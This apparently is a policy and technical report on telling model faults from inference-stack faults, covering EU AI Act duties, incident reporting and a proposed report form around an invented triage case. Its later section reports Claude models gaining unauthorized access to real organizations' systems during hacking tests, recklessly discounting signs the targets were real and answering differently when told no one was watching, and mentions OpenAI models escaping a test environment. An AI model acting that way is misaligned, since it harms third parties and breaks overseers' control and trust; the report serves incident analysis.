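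A signature proves what the provider claimed, but the claim may be false. A server could record the hash of the 16-bit weights while running the 4-bit copy, perhaps because of a configuration error. Replaying enough of these records with Token-DiFR would reveal the mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues also propose saving a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which revealed 4-bit weights after two output tokens. The provider would have to modify its software to save the fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't show that the sampling was correct.

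In hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the operator can't read. A customer can compare the hash with that of an approved version. If the approved software also checks the weights and signs each answer, the customer has evidence that a given answer came from those weights. An attestation made after an incident would not show what produced the earlier answer.

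| | Signed record | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the customer has to trust | The provider, unless somebody replays the records | The chip's maker and whoever approved the software |
| Can it reveal an outdated template? | Yes, if it includes the assembled prompt | Only if the approved version specifies the template |
| Can it reveal a false claim about the weights? | Only through replay | Yes, if the approved software checks the weights |
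| What the provider has to change | Its logging | Its hardware setup and its software |

A mathematical proof of the whole calculation would remove the need to trust the provider or the chip, but producing one would take far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days for one stage and 18 for another.

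Attestation protects better against a provider that lies about its weights, but a signed record is cheaper and more informative when the provider makes an honest mistake, such as using the outdated template. In the triage case, the record would show the exact text the model read and which copy of the weights the provider claimed to have used, and the 86% estimate depends on both.

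## Working out each party's duties under the EU AI Act

Whether an inference provider has to keep such records depends on its role under the EU AI Act. "Inference provider" isn't one of the Act's roles, so an investigator has to check each existing role to see whether it applies.

The strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and others because they belong to a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The table follows the definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, except for the last row, which comes from Article 25.

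| Role | Who has it | Does an inference provider fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a GPAI model | Whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | Usually not, since the developer did both |
| System provider | Whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Only if it sells a system of its own or takes over the role under Article 25 |
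| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than privately | Not for its customers' products |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes an AI system available on the EU market | Only if it passes on a whole system |
| Third-party supplier | Whoever supplies a model, service or component for a high-risk system | Yes, if a customer's system is high-risk |

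The Act's list of "operators" includes providers, deployers, distributors, importers, product manufacturers and authorized representatives, but not third-party suppliers. This omission affects who can be fined and who can be ordered to keep evidence.

Under the Act, only an AI system can have a distributor, so a company that merely passes on access to a model isn't a distributor. But the Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An endpoint with its own instructions, filters and chat page may well meet that definition. The inference provider would then be the system's provider if it had developed the endpoint and sold it under its own name, or a distributor if it resold another company's system.

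### Who counts as the model's provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company counts as placing a GPAI model on the market. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Placing a model on the market means being the first to supply it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. A company can do this through a download, an API or a cloud service. If a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company runs, the provider is the developer, not the company running the repository. An inference provider that later downloads the weights and sells access to them neither developed the model nor supplied it first, so it normally isn't the model's provider either.

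The answer can change if the developer supplied its model only outside the EU and clearly ruled out any use inside it. A company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU then becomes the provider of the model as well. The guidelines don't cover an inference provider that ignores the restriction and sells only access to the bare model there. It would be the first to supply the model in the EU, but it wouldn't have developed it.

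The provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model has to give documentation to companies that build the model into AI systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and the instructions and infrastructure needed to integrate it. An inference provider that only runs the model isn't building a system, so the model's provider doesn't have to give it this documentation, even though the inference provider has to set up the template and the engine correctly.

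Developers of open-weight models might not have to provide the documentation to anyone. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source license, except the most advanced ones, which it classifies as having "systemic risk". To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission expects the usage information to include the technical means for building the model into a system, which "may include the appropriate configuration". A developer that releases a chat model without a template could therefore have trouble claiming the exemption, though it could argue that "may" makes the configuration optional.

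### Compression and the one-third threshold

A company can also become the provider of a GPAI model by modifying somebody else's. The Commission treats it as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

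Compressing a model takes far less compute than the threshold. Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10²³ in total. The threshold is a third of that, 2 × 10²³. A compression method that runs 250,000 tokens of sample text through the model, at about two operations per weight for each token, needs around 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the threshold is 40 million times higher. Changing the chat template involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged.

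An inference provider that compresses a model is unlikely to become the model's provider under the Act, at least while the Commission keeps its current approach. The Commission's answers to common questions describe modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold for computation. Its guidelines are less strict, because they call for a case-by-case assessment. Someone could therefore argue that computation is only an indicator and that the real test is how much the model changed. On that reading, a collapse in refusals like the worst that Kadadekar found might count as a significant change in systemic risk if it happened to one of the most advanced models.

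The legal status of a 4-bit copy can depend on who made it. If the developer compresses its own model, the Commission treats the copy as the same model, and the developer's duties extend to it. An inference provider that makes the same copy will usually owe no duties as a model provider.

The developer may still have to consider these compressed copies if its model has systemic risk. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to 4-bit compression, which is common, takes little compute and is easy to foresee. A developer of a very advanced open-weight model would be wise to test compressed copies as part of the risk assessment it already has to do.

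If an inference provider modified a model enough to count as its provider under the Act, it would have to document only the modification and any data used to make it, for most models. That record would be useful to an investigator, but unfortunately few modifiers will have to make one. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and take on the risk assessment.

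### Three ways to take over a high-risk system

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
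- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital could take over the role of provider by changing a system's purpose. This would probably happen if it used an ordinary chat assistant to sort emergency patients, and the hospital would then have far more duties than a deployer.

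The previous provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Act already required it to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The Omnibus specifies that this includes adequate technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes.

This duty could apply to an inference provider if its endpoint counts as an AI system. If a software company turned the endpoint into a triage tool, it would become the new provider, and the inference provider would have to tell it about known failures, such as a compressed copy of the model misjudging urgent symptoms. But the duty has two large gaps. It covers only failures the inference provider knows about, so one that never tests its compressed copies has little to disclose. It also doesn't apply if the inference provider has clearly specified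 that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which it could easily do by adding a sentence to its terms.

### Can a host's change be a substantial modification?

An inference provider might also become a system provider by accident. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes the change after the system has gone on the market or into service.
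2. The system provider didn't foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.
3. The change affects whether the system meets those requirements, or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose a software company assessed its product with the original 16-bit weights, and the inference provider later switched to a 4-bit copy without telling anyone. The change came after launch, and the software company hadn't planned for it. High-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life, so a large enough rise in dangerous answers would affect compliance. The switch seems to fit the literal definition.

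The literal reading would have strange results, though. The inference provider would become responsible for a medical product it may never have heard of, and one change to a popular endpoint could make it the provider of hundreds of systems at once. The software company would stop being the provider of its own product because it had chosen an unreliable host. It makes more sense to treat the inference provider as the supplier of a component and leave the software company responsible for the finished system. Article 25's separate rule for suppliers supports this reading, but the text doesn't rule out the literal one.

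An outdated chat template fits the definition even less well. If the developer published a new template and the inference provider kept the old one, the inference provider changed nothing, so there was no modification. There was also no modification if a 4-bit copy was already in use when the software company assessed its product. Who counts as the system provider can therefore depend on when each change was made.

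Official guidance may settle some of this. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), reports that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Until these appear, a software company can protect itself by stating in its assessment which precisions and template versions it has tested and will accept. A later change within those limits would then have been planned.

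### The written agreement with suppliers

Inference providers fit best under Article 25(4), the rule on suppliers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system provider needs to comply with the Act. Hosting a model is a service, so an inference provider whose customer builds a high-risk system on its endpoint appears to need such an agreement, even if the Act doesn't class it as a provider.

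The rule exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source license. vLLM's publishers therefore don't need an agreement with every hospital supplier, even though an inference engine like vLLM can change a model's answers. An inference provider that runs vLLM for customers isn't exempt, because it sells a service rather than publishing one under an open license.

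This exemption does not cover GPAI models, so on paper the developer of an open-weight GPAI model needs a written agreement with every company that uses the model in a high-risk system. That would be hard to achieve, since a software company may simply have picked the model from an inference provider's list.

The European Union also introduced fines for breaching the rules on helping a new provider and on supplier agreements. The new provision covers the obligations of "providers and operators". A pure supplier is neither, so it's unclear whether an authority could fine an inference provider for refusing to sign an agreement, but it clearly could fine the system provider for not having one.

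### The logging gap

High-risk systems must automatically record events while they run, and the system provider must keep the resulting logs, but only to the extent that it controls them. Schnurr points out that a company that uses a model through an API typically can't see the API provider's logs, and that a cloud customer may have only partial access to logs.

The inference provider holds the most important evidence of a stack fault, such as the assembled prompt and the hash of the weights, if it recorded them at all. A software company can therefore keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to tell a stack fault from a model fault.

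The Omnibus lets the AI Office order operators to retain all data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, but only for certain systems. These are mainly systems for which the same company or group developed both the model and the system, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The power excludes systems related to the regulated products in Annex I. It also does not cover an inference provider acting only as a supplier, because such a provider is not an operator.

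That leaves the written agreement. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should disclose whether they keep logs, share relevant ones when the system provider suspects a risk, and give access to logs from cloud services. Such an agreement would help only if the two companies signed it before the incident, because the inference provider cannot share logs it never created. The agreement should specify which records the inference provider must create and how long it must keep them.

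### How far up the chain should the duties go?

Taken literally, the supplier rule requires the system provider to have agreements with its suppliers' suppliers as well as its own. If it builds an AI agent from ten services, and each of those depends on three further suppliers, it would need 40 agreements, 30 of them with companies it may not be able to identify. Schnurr proposes that the system provider deal only with the ten suppliers it has contracts with, and that each of these collect what it needs from its own suppliers.

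Schnurr would also limit the duties to suppliers that contract directly with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could opt out by clearly prohibiting high-risk uses. The opt-out wouldn't protect a supplier that had advertised its service for such uses, or that otherwise knew about the use and accepted it.

These limits exist mainly because broad duties would reach suppliers with no real part in high-risk uses. For example, an agent sorting job applications might call an ordinary web search service, and the search company would not know that its results had entered a high-risk system. If every such company had to answer detailed compliance questions, the burden would spread far beyond the systems the Act treats as risky. Some suppliers might refuse to serve high-risk customers, which could keep useful AI out of fields such as medicine.

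The objection is convincing for a search engine but much weaker for an inference provider. Schnurr suggests that the more a supplier's product affects a system's risks, the more the system provider should be able to demand from that supplier. An inference provider affects nearly every answer, so by this standard it should have to disclose a great deal.

The direct-contract limit would also exempt most developers of open-weight models, because they have no contract with the companies that use their weights. That is hard to reconcile with the decision to exclude GPAI models from the open-source exemption. Passing requests through the inference provider wouldn't solve the problem, since its only contract with the developer is often the license it accepted when it downloaded the weights. In such cases the system provider would have to rely on what the developer has published.

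Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper. Microsoft sells access to hosted models and would benefit from narrow duties. The paper states that its views are the author's own, and its arguments don't depend on who supported the series.

Schnurr's most useful proposal for preventing stack faults is to combine information that suppliers send unprompted with information they provide on request. A customer can't ask about a change it has never heard of, so the inference provider should announce a new precision, engine or template before using it. Requests are better suited to investigations, when the customer knows which hour and which answer to examine. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or a trusted third party could check details that may be too sensitive to share with a customer. However, sending these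 details to a regulator instead of the customer would require further official guidance, because the Act frames the duty as owed to the system provider.

### What applies now and what comes later

Most of the rules that would help with a stack fault don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The other dates below appear in the Commission's guidelines and in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

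| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices, and a duty on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine GPAI model providers |
| August 2, 2027 | GPAI duties for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 |
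| December 2, 2027 | Main duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including logging and Article 25 |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for systems that are high-risk because of a product in Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies with an unchanged design. It's unclear whether running a system at a different numerical precision or on a different inference engine counts as a design change. If it does, an inference provider could end its customer's exemption without the customer noticing.

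### The duties in the triage case

If the stroke patient were injured today, the model's developer would be the only company in the chain with detailed duties already in force, and an open-source license might exempt it from the documentation duty. The main duties of the software company, as system provider, and the hospital, as deployer, start on December 2, 2027, or possibly later if the assistant was already on the market. The inference provider is most likely a third-party supplier. Compressing the weights almost certainly didn't make it the model's provider, and keeping an old template probably didn't make it the system provider. Switching to the 4-bit copy after the software company's assessment might make it the system provider once Article 25 applies. For now, the Act doesn't require the inference provider to announce the 4-bit copy, keep the assembled prompt or hand over its logs.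 From December 2027, the software company will need a written agreement with the inference provider and should use it to require all three. Whether the patient receives compensation depends on other laws.

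## Writing an incident report that separates model faults from stack faults

The software company behind the triage assistant may have to report the stroke patient's injury before anyone knows what caused the bad advice. The inference provider holds most of the evidence but usually has no duty to report. A useful report therefore states which layers have been tested, which could still be at fault and who holds the missing records.

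### Who has to report, and how fast

Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the system provider responsible for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. The online copy of the law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives these limits:

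| What happened | Latest time for a report after the company learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The sooner the system provider establishes that its system caused or probably caused the harm, the sooner it has to report. After a death, the same applies once it suspects that its system was the cause.

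Some companies report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are mainly companies that developed both the model and the system. The triage company built on somebody else's model, so it would report to the national authority.

A hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the system provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the system provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the hospital.

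An inference provider has no duty under Article 73 unless it has become the system provider. It must help with a report only if its supplier agreement requires it.

If the triage assistant legally counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the company would report the injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. A good report would still need the same fields.

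### Whether the EU duty already applies

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73 isn't in that chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, takes this view for systems that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products.

The duty probably has little practical effect yet. The rules that define high-risk systems are among those postponed, so it is hard to say whom Article 73 binds. Every product on sale today is also exempt as an older system, at least until its design changes significantly. It is safest to plan for the duty to matter once the postponed rules apply, which for emergency triage is December 2, 2027. A company that has a serious incident before then could still ask the authority whether it wants a report.

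The Commission's guidance doesn't settle the question because it is still a draft, although the Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation that ran from September to November 7 that year. In July 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the final version had still not been published, and none seems to have appeared since.

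The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that companies have complained that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The draft clarifies some of these terms. For example, it counts an injury as serious if it puts someone in the hospital or prolongs their stay.

### Why a stack fault counts

Article 73 concerns an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, not of a model. Under the European Commission's draft, a system malfunctions when one of its functions doesn't perform as intended, or when it falls short of the performance in its technical documentation. The draft's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behavior. If a 4-bit copy or an outdated template makes the triage assistant misjudge strokes, the system has malfunctioned even though the original weights are sound. The software company then has to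 report a fault that its inference provider introduced.

The malfunction also has to cause the harm, directly or indirectly. Under the draft, it does so if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the triage case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot.

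This test is easier to meet than a test of whether the stack caused the injury. Prompt treatment would have had a 60% chance of preventing the patient's injury, so the bad advice is a probable cause, whichever layer produced it. The company can report without calculating how likely it is that the stack was responsible.

The 15 days can therefore start long before anyone knows the cause. The definition of a "serious incident" requires a connection between the harm and the system, so a company can reasonably argue that it isn't aware of one until it has made that connection. But it can make the connection without knowing which layer failed. If the company needs more time, Article 73 lets it submit an incomplete first report and complete it later.

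Deployment faults are less certain to count. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors or from a use that was neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable. A missing instruction about strokes would still count, because the software company wrote the instructions. If a nurse had typed in another patient's symptoms, the injury might not be reportable.

The Act doesn't require reports of faults that cause no serious harm, so Anthropic's three serving bugs of 2025 probably wouldn't have had to be reported. An authority that hears only about serious incidents will learn about most stack faults late.

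### How a routine update can destroy the evidence

After reporting an incident, the system provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Under the European Commission's draft, such alterations include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved, as well as changes to log files and anything else that makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct.

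This rule binds the system provider but not the company that runs the model. Suppose the software company launches the triage assistant in January 2028, and the stroke patient's injury happens on March 6:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 6 | The assistant tells the patient to wait |
| March 8 | The hospital connects the injury with the assistant |
| March 9 | The hospital tells the software company, which now has until March 24 to report |
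| March 13 | The inference provider installs its regular update, which replaces the engine and the old template, and deletes request logs that are a week old |
| March 15 | The software company asks which template and which copy of the weights handled the request |

By March 15 the evidence of what caused the injury may be gone, probably without anyone having broken Article 73. The inference provider didn't know about the injury and had no duty to keep its old setup. The update also removed the old template, so an investigator who tested the endpoint on March 15 could wrongly blame the weights or the hospital.

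The software company can prevent this only if it acts quickly and its contract with the inference provider allows it. It should ask the provider on March 9 to save the complete setup and the patient's logs. The contract should require the provider to comply within hours.

The company can preserve evidence and still act quickly to stop a dangerous assistant. Article 73 requires it to inform the authorities before changing the setup, but not to wait for their permission. It could ask for a copy of the setup, notify the authority and switch to the current template on the same day. Or it could turn the assistant off, which protects patients without altering the setup that investigators need to examine.

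### Duties on model developers

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Unlike the main rules for high-risk systems, this duty already applies. The Commission published a reporting template for it on November 4, 2025.

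The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. It also calls for a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. A developer could describe a stack fault under those factors, but often only if it runs the model itself. If a third party hosts its open weights, the developer may never hear of the incident. The code doesn't cover the inference provider, which could describe the stack, unless it counts as the model's provider.

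The Act also leaves unclear which model incidents are reportable, because it defines a serious incident only for AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Regulators can also ask for information themselves. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

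Since September 11, 2026, makers of products with digital elements have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A template that somebody had tampered with might qualify if it belonged to a product the law covers, but an outdated template wouldn't, because it is an ordinary mistake.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must give the incident's date, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved their internal use of the model, but they don't have to give a cause. New York's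 RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a usual limit of 72 hours.

None of these state laws is aimed at a company that only hosts a model. They also wouldn't help the stroke patient, because they cover events such as the theft of weights, loss of control over a model and catastrophic harm. A report that met only their minimum requirements could leave out everything that distinguishes a model fault from a stack fault.

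### What existing frameworks record

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, and the Commission says it wants its own approach to align with it. The OECD calls an event an incident if AI caused actual harm and a hazard if it could have caused harm. The hazard category covers stack faults that a company catches before they cause harm, which Article 73 does not cover. The framework has headings for the data, the model and the system's task, among others, but none for the software and hardware that run the model. A reporter could describe these in free text, but an analyst couldn't then easily count how many incidents involved compressed weights.

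The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed. An inference provider doesn't fit naturally into the developer or deployer role, and journalists rarely know which company ran the model. The database is useful for finding similar cases, but it usually can't show which layer failed.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, comes closer to what an investigator needs. It divides causes into system factors, contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). It recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, much of which is unavailable to public databases. But what looks like a cognitive error can come from outside the model,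 as it did when Claude Code kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Someone who classified that error from the transcript alone might not have looked for another cause, so a report also needs to describe the setup that produced the error.

### When the environment and the model are both at fault

An incident report should allow for more than one cause, as Anthropic's account of its own security incidents shows. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to a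 failure of the test setup and its operation than to an alignment failure, meaning a flaw in how the model behaves.

In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned as well. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued the task. But it also believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

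Much of the new evidence came from a kind of replay. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original runs, changed the evidence in front of them and observed what they did:

| Model | What the replays showed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorized the attack. |
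| An internal research model | It had stopped in the original run after realizing that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. |

The internal model's result shows that a single run can be misleading. In July, Anthropic presented this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, while warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The replays suggest the decision was partly luck.

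A separate test also suggests a model fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions. But this was a different test, and Anthropic had not finished analyzing the incident.

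By the definitions used for the triage assistant, the open connection was a deployment fault, because it gave the models access they weren't supposed to have. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. The models' recklessness was a model fault. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests a stack fault, which would be a problem in how the servers turned weights into answers. On a form with room for only one cause, Anthropic would have had to leave out either the connection or the behavior, and fixing only one would have left the other in place.

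Anthropic's count of incidents also changed. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as severe. If the July report had been final, it would have given the wrong number of incidents and a judgment Anthropic no longer held.

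An incident report can quote a model's explanation of its own behavior but shouldn't treat it as proof of the cause. Anthropic said its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they rested only on what Claude had said it believed. In later questioning, Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

A report also doesn't have to explain how training produced a model fault. Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning and didn't find one, but it could still measure the behavior. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

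### A proposed set of fields

The following fields are a proposal, not an official form. They are meant to supplement whatever the authority requires, and they cover what an investigator would need to repeat the tests:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Harm and output | What happened, when, and the exact answer or action involved |
| Model and hash | The model's name and version, and the hash of the file that the server loaded |
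| Precision | Bits per weight and for the cache, the compression method, and who made the copy |
| Template and prompt | The template's version, and the assembled prompt the model read |
| Engine and hardware | Software version, type and number of chips, and server load if known |
| Endpoint | Which company ran the model, at what address, and any router or reseller in between |
| Settings and filters | The sampling settings requested, those the server applied, the seed, and any active filters |
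| System around the model | Instructions, tools, permissions and human supervision |
| Changes since the incident | Each update, with its date and whether anyone saved the old version |
| Replay rates | How often the behavior returned on each version of the stack, with the number of runs |
| Layers ruled out | Each layer, and the test or record that ruled it out |
| Causes and confidence | Every suspected cause, with the evidence for it and a separate level of confidence |
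| Missing evidence | What is missing, who holds it or last held it, and when somebody asked for it |
| Revisions | What changed from the previous version, and why |

Every field must accept "unknown" as an entry. Otherwise, a company that doesn't know which template its host used may enter the one the host was supposed to use, and readers won't be able to tell that it's a guess. The form should also separate "ruled out" from "no fault found", because a layer that nobody tested can easily be recorded as "no fault found".

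The confidence levels shouldn't have to add up to 100%. Anthropic, for example, could be almost certain about both the open connection and the models' recklessness. But as the triage replays showed, the data often can't determine each fault's share of the blame.

### The triage report, before and after the replays

For the completed example, suppose the inference provider saved its old setup and the patient's logs before its update on March 13. The software company sends an incomplete report on March 24 and a revised one on June 2. All the entries are invented, and the replay results come from the four-way test described earlier.

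| Field | First report, March 24 | Revised report, June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and output | The assistant told a patient with signs of a stroke to wait; injury followed; answer attached | Doctors put the chance that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury at 60% |
| Model and hash | Name of the open-weight model; hash unknown | Hash matches the host's compressed copy |
| Precision | Unknown | 4-bit weights, compressed by the host; cache at 16 bits |
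| Template and prompt | Unknown; the product's log holds only the conversation | Outdated template; assembled prompt attached |
| Engine and hardware | Unknown | Engine version and chips listed; server load unknown |
| Endpoint | Host's name and address; no router | No change |
| Settings and filters | Temperature as requested; the rest unknown | Host applied the requested settings; no filter active; seed missing |
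| System around the model | No instruction about strokes; no nurse checked the answer | No change |
| Changes since the incident | Unknown | Host replaced the engine and template on March 13 and saved the old versions |
| Replay rates | None yet | Unsafe advice in 3 of 200 runs as specified and 21 of 200 as served |
| Layers ruled out | None | Routing, by the host's logs; filters, because none was active |
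| Causes and confidence | Bad advice probably contributed to the injury; layer unknown | Stack fault: very likely raised the rate; estimated chance that it caused this advice at least 86%, with an interval of 53% to 96%. Model fault: present at a low rate of about 1.5%. Deployment fault: possible, effect of a better instruction untested |
| Missing evidence | Host holds the setup and logs; requested March 9 | Nobody recorded the seed or the server load |
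| Revisions | First version | Added the host's records and the replay results |

The first report doesn't assign blame, which is right for March 24. The authority can still act on it because it identifies the host and the records that somebody has to protect. If other hospitals have reported similar injuries involving the same endpoint, the authority can connect the cases before any company has found the cause.

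The revised report also leaves open how much the template and the 4-bit copy each contributed. The missing instruction and the absent nurse remain possible causes. A company under pressure to close the case might report "outdated template, now fixed", and the 4-bit copy would keep running at other hospitals.

If the inference provider had saved nothing, the fields for the template, precision and engine would still read "unknown" in June. The software company should then describe a stack fault as untested rather than unlikely.

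### Cost, trade secrets and blame

Most of the fields take little effort to record if software fills them in when the model answers. The server already has access to its template, its settings and the file it loaded, so it can log them.

Replays cost more, though most of the cost may be labor. The triage test needed 800 answers. At 2,000 tokens each, they would use 1.6 million tokens and cost about $5 at an assumed price of $3 per million. Setting up the reference implementation would take additional work, and a doctor who needs one minute to label each answer would spend more than 13 hours on them.

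Long agent tasks take much more time to replay. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and repeating a 20-hour run 200 times would take 4,000 hours of running time. That is too much to demand after every complaint, so a sensible rule would require the record of the setup every time, but full replays only after serious harm or when several reports point to the same endpoint. For agents, the investigator can restart the run from a few important steps, as Anthropic did.

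Inference providers may also object that their engine changes and compression methods are trade secrets. The objection has some merit because they compete on efficiency. But most of the report's fields reveal little. A hash identifies a file without disclosing its contents, and an entry such as "4-bit weights, template from last year" doesn't reveal how the host made its servers fast. More sensitive details can go to a regulator or a trusted third party, as Schnurr suggested for suppliers in general. Anthropic published one transcript from its incidents and withheld others to protect the affected organizations, while METR had wide access to transcripts and staff under its agreement.

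The incentive to blame another company is harder to deal with. The software company, which writes the report, would rather find a stack fault than a missing instruction, while the inference provider, which holds the records, would rather find a model fault. The developer may not even be asked for its view. The Commission has tried to reduce the fear of reporting, and act legal notes that a report under the template for models with systemic risk isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may persuade companies to report, but they can still choose a convenient cause.

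An incident report should require evidence for each entry. Each company should fill in and sign the fields about its own layer, and the report should name who ran each test. A company that claims to have ruled out its own layer should include the supporting replay or record. If another company disagrees, it should be able to run the same test and attach its result. The inference provider can still submit a false log, so in serious cases an independent investigator should check the saved setup against the original answers.

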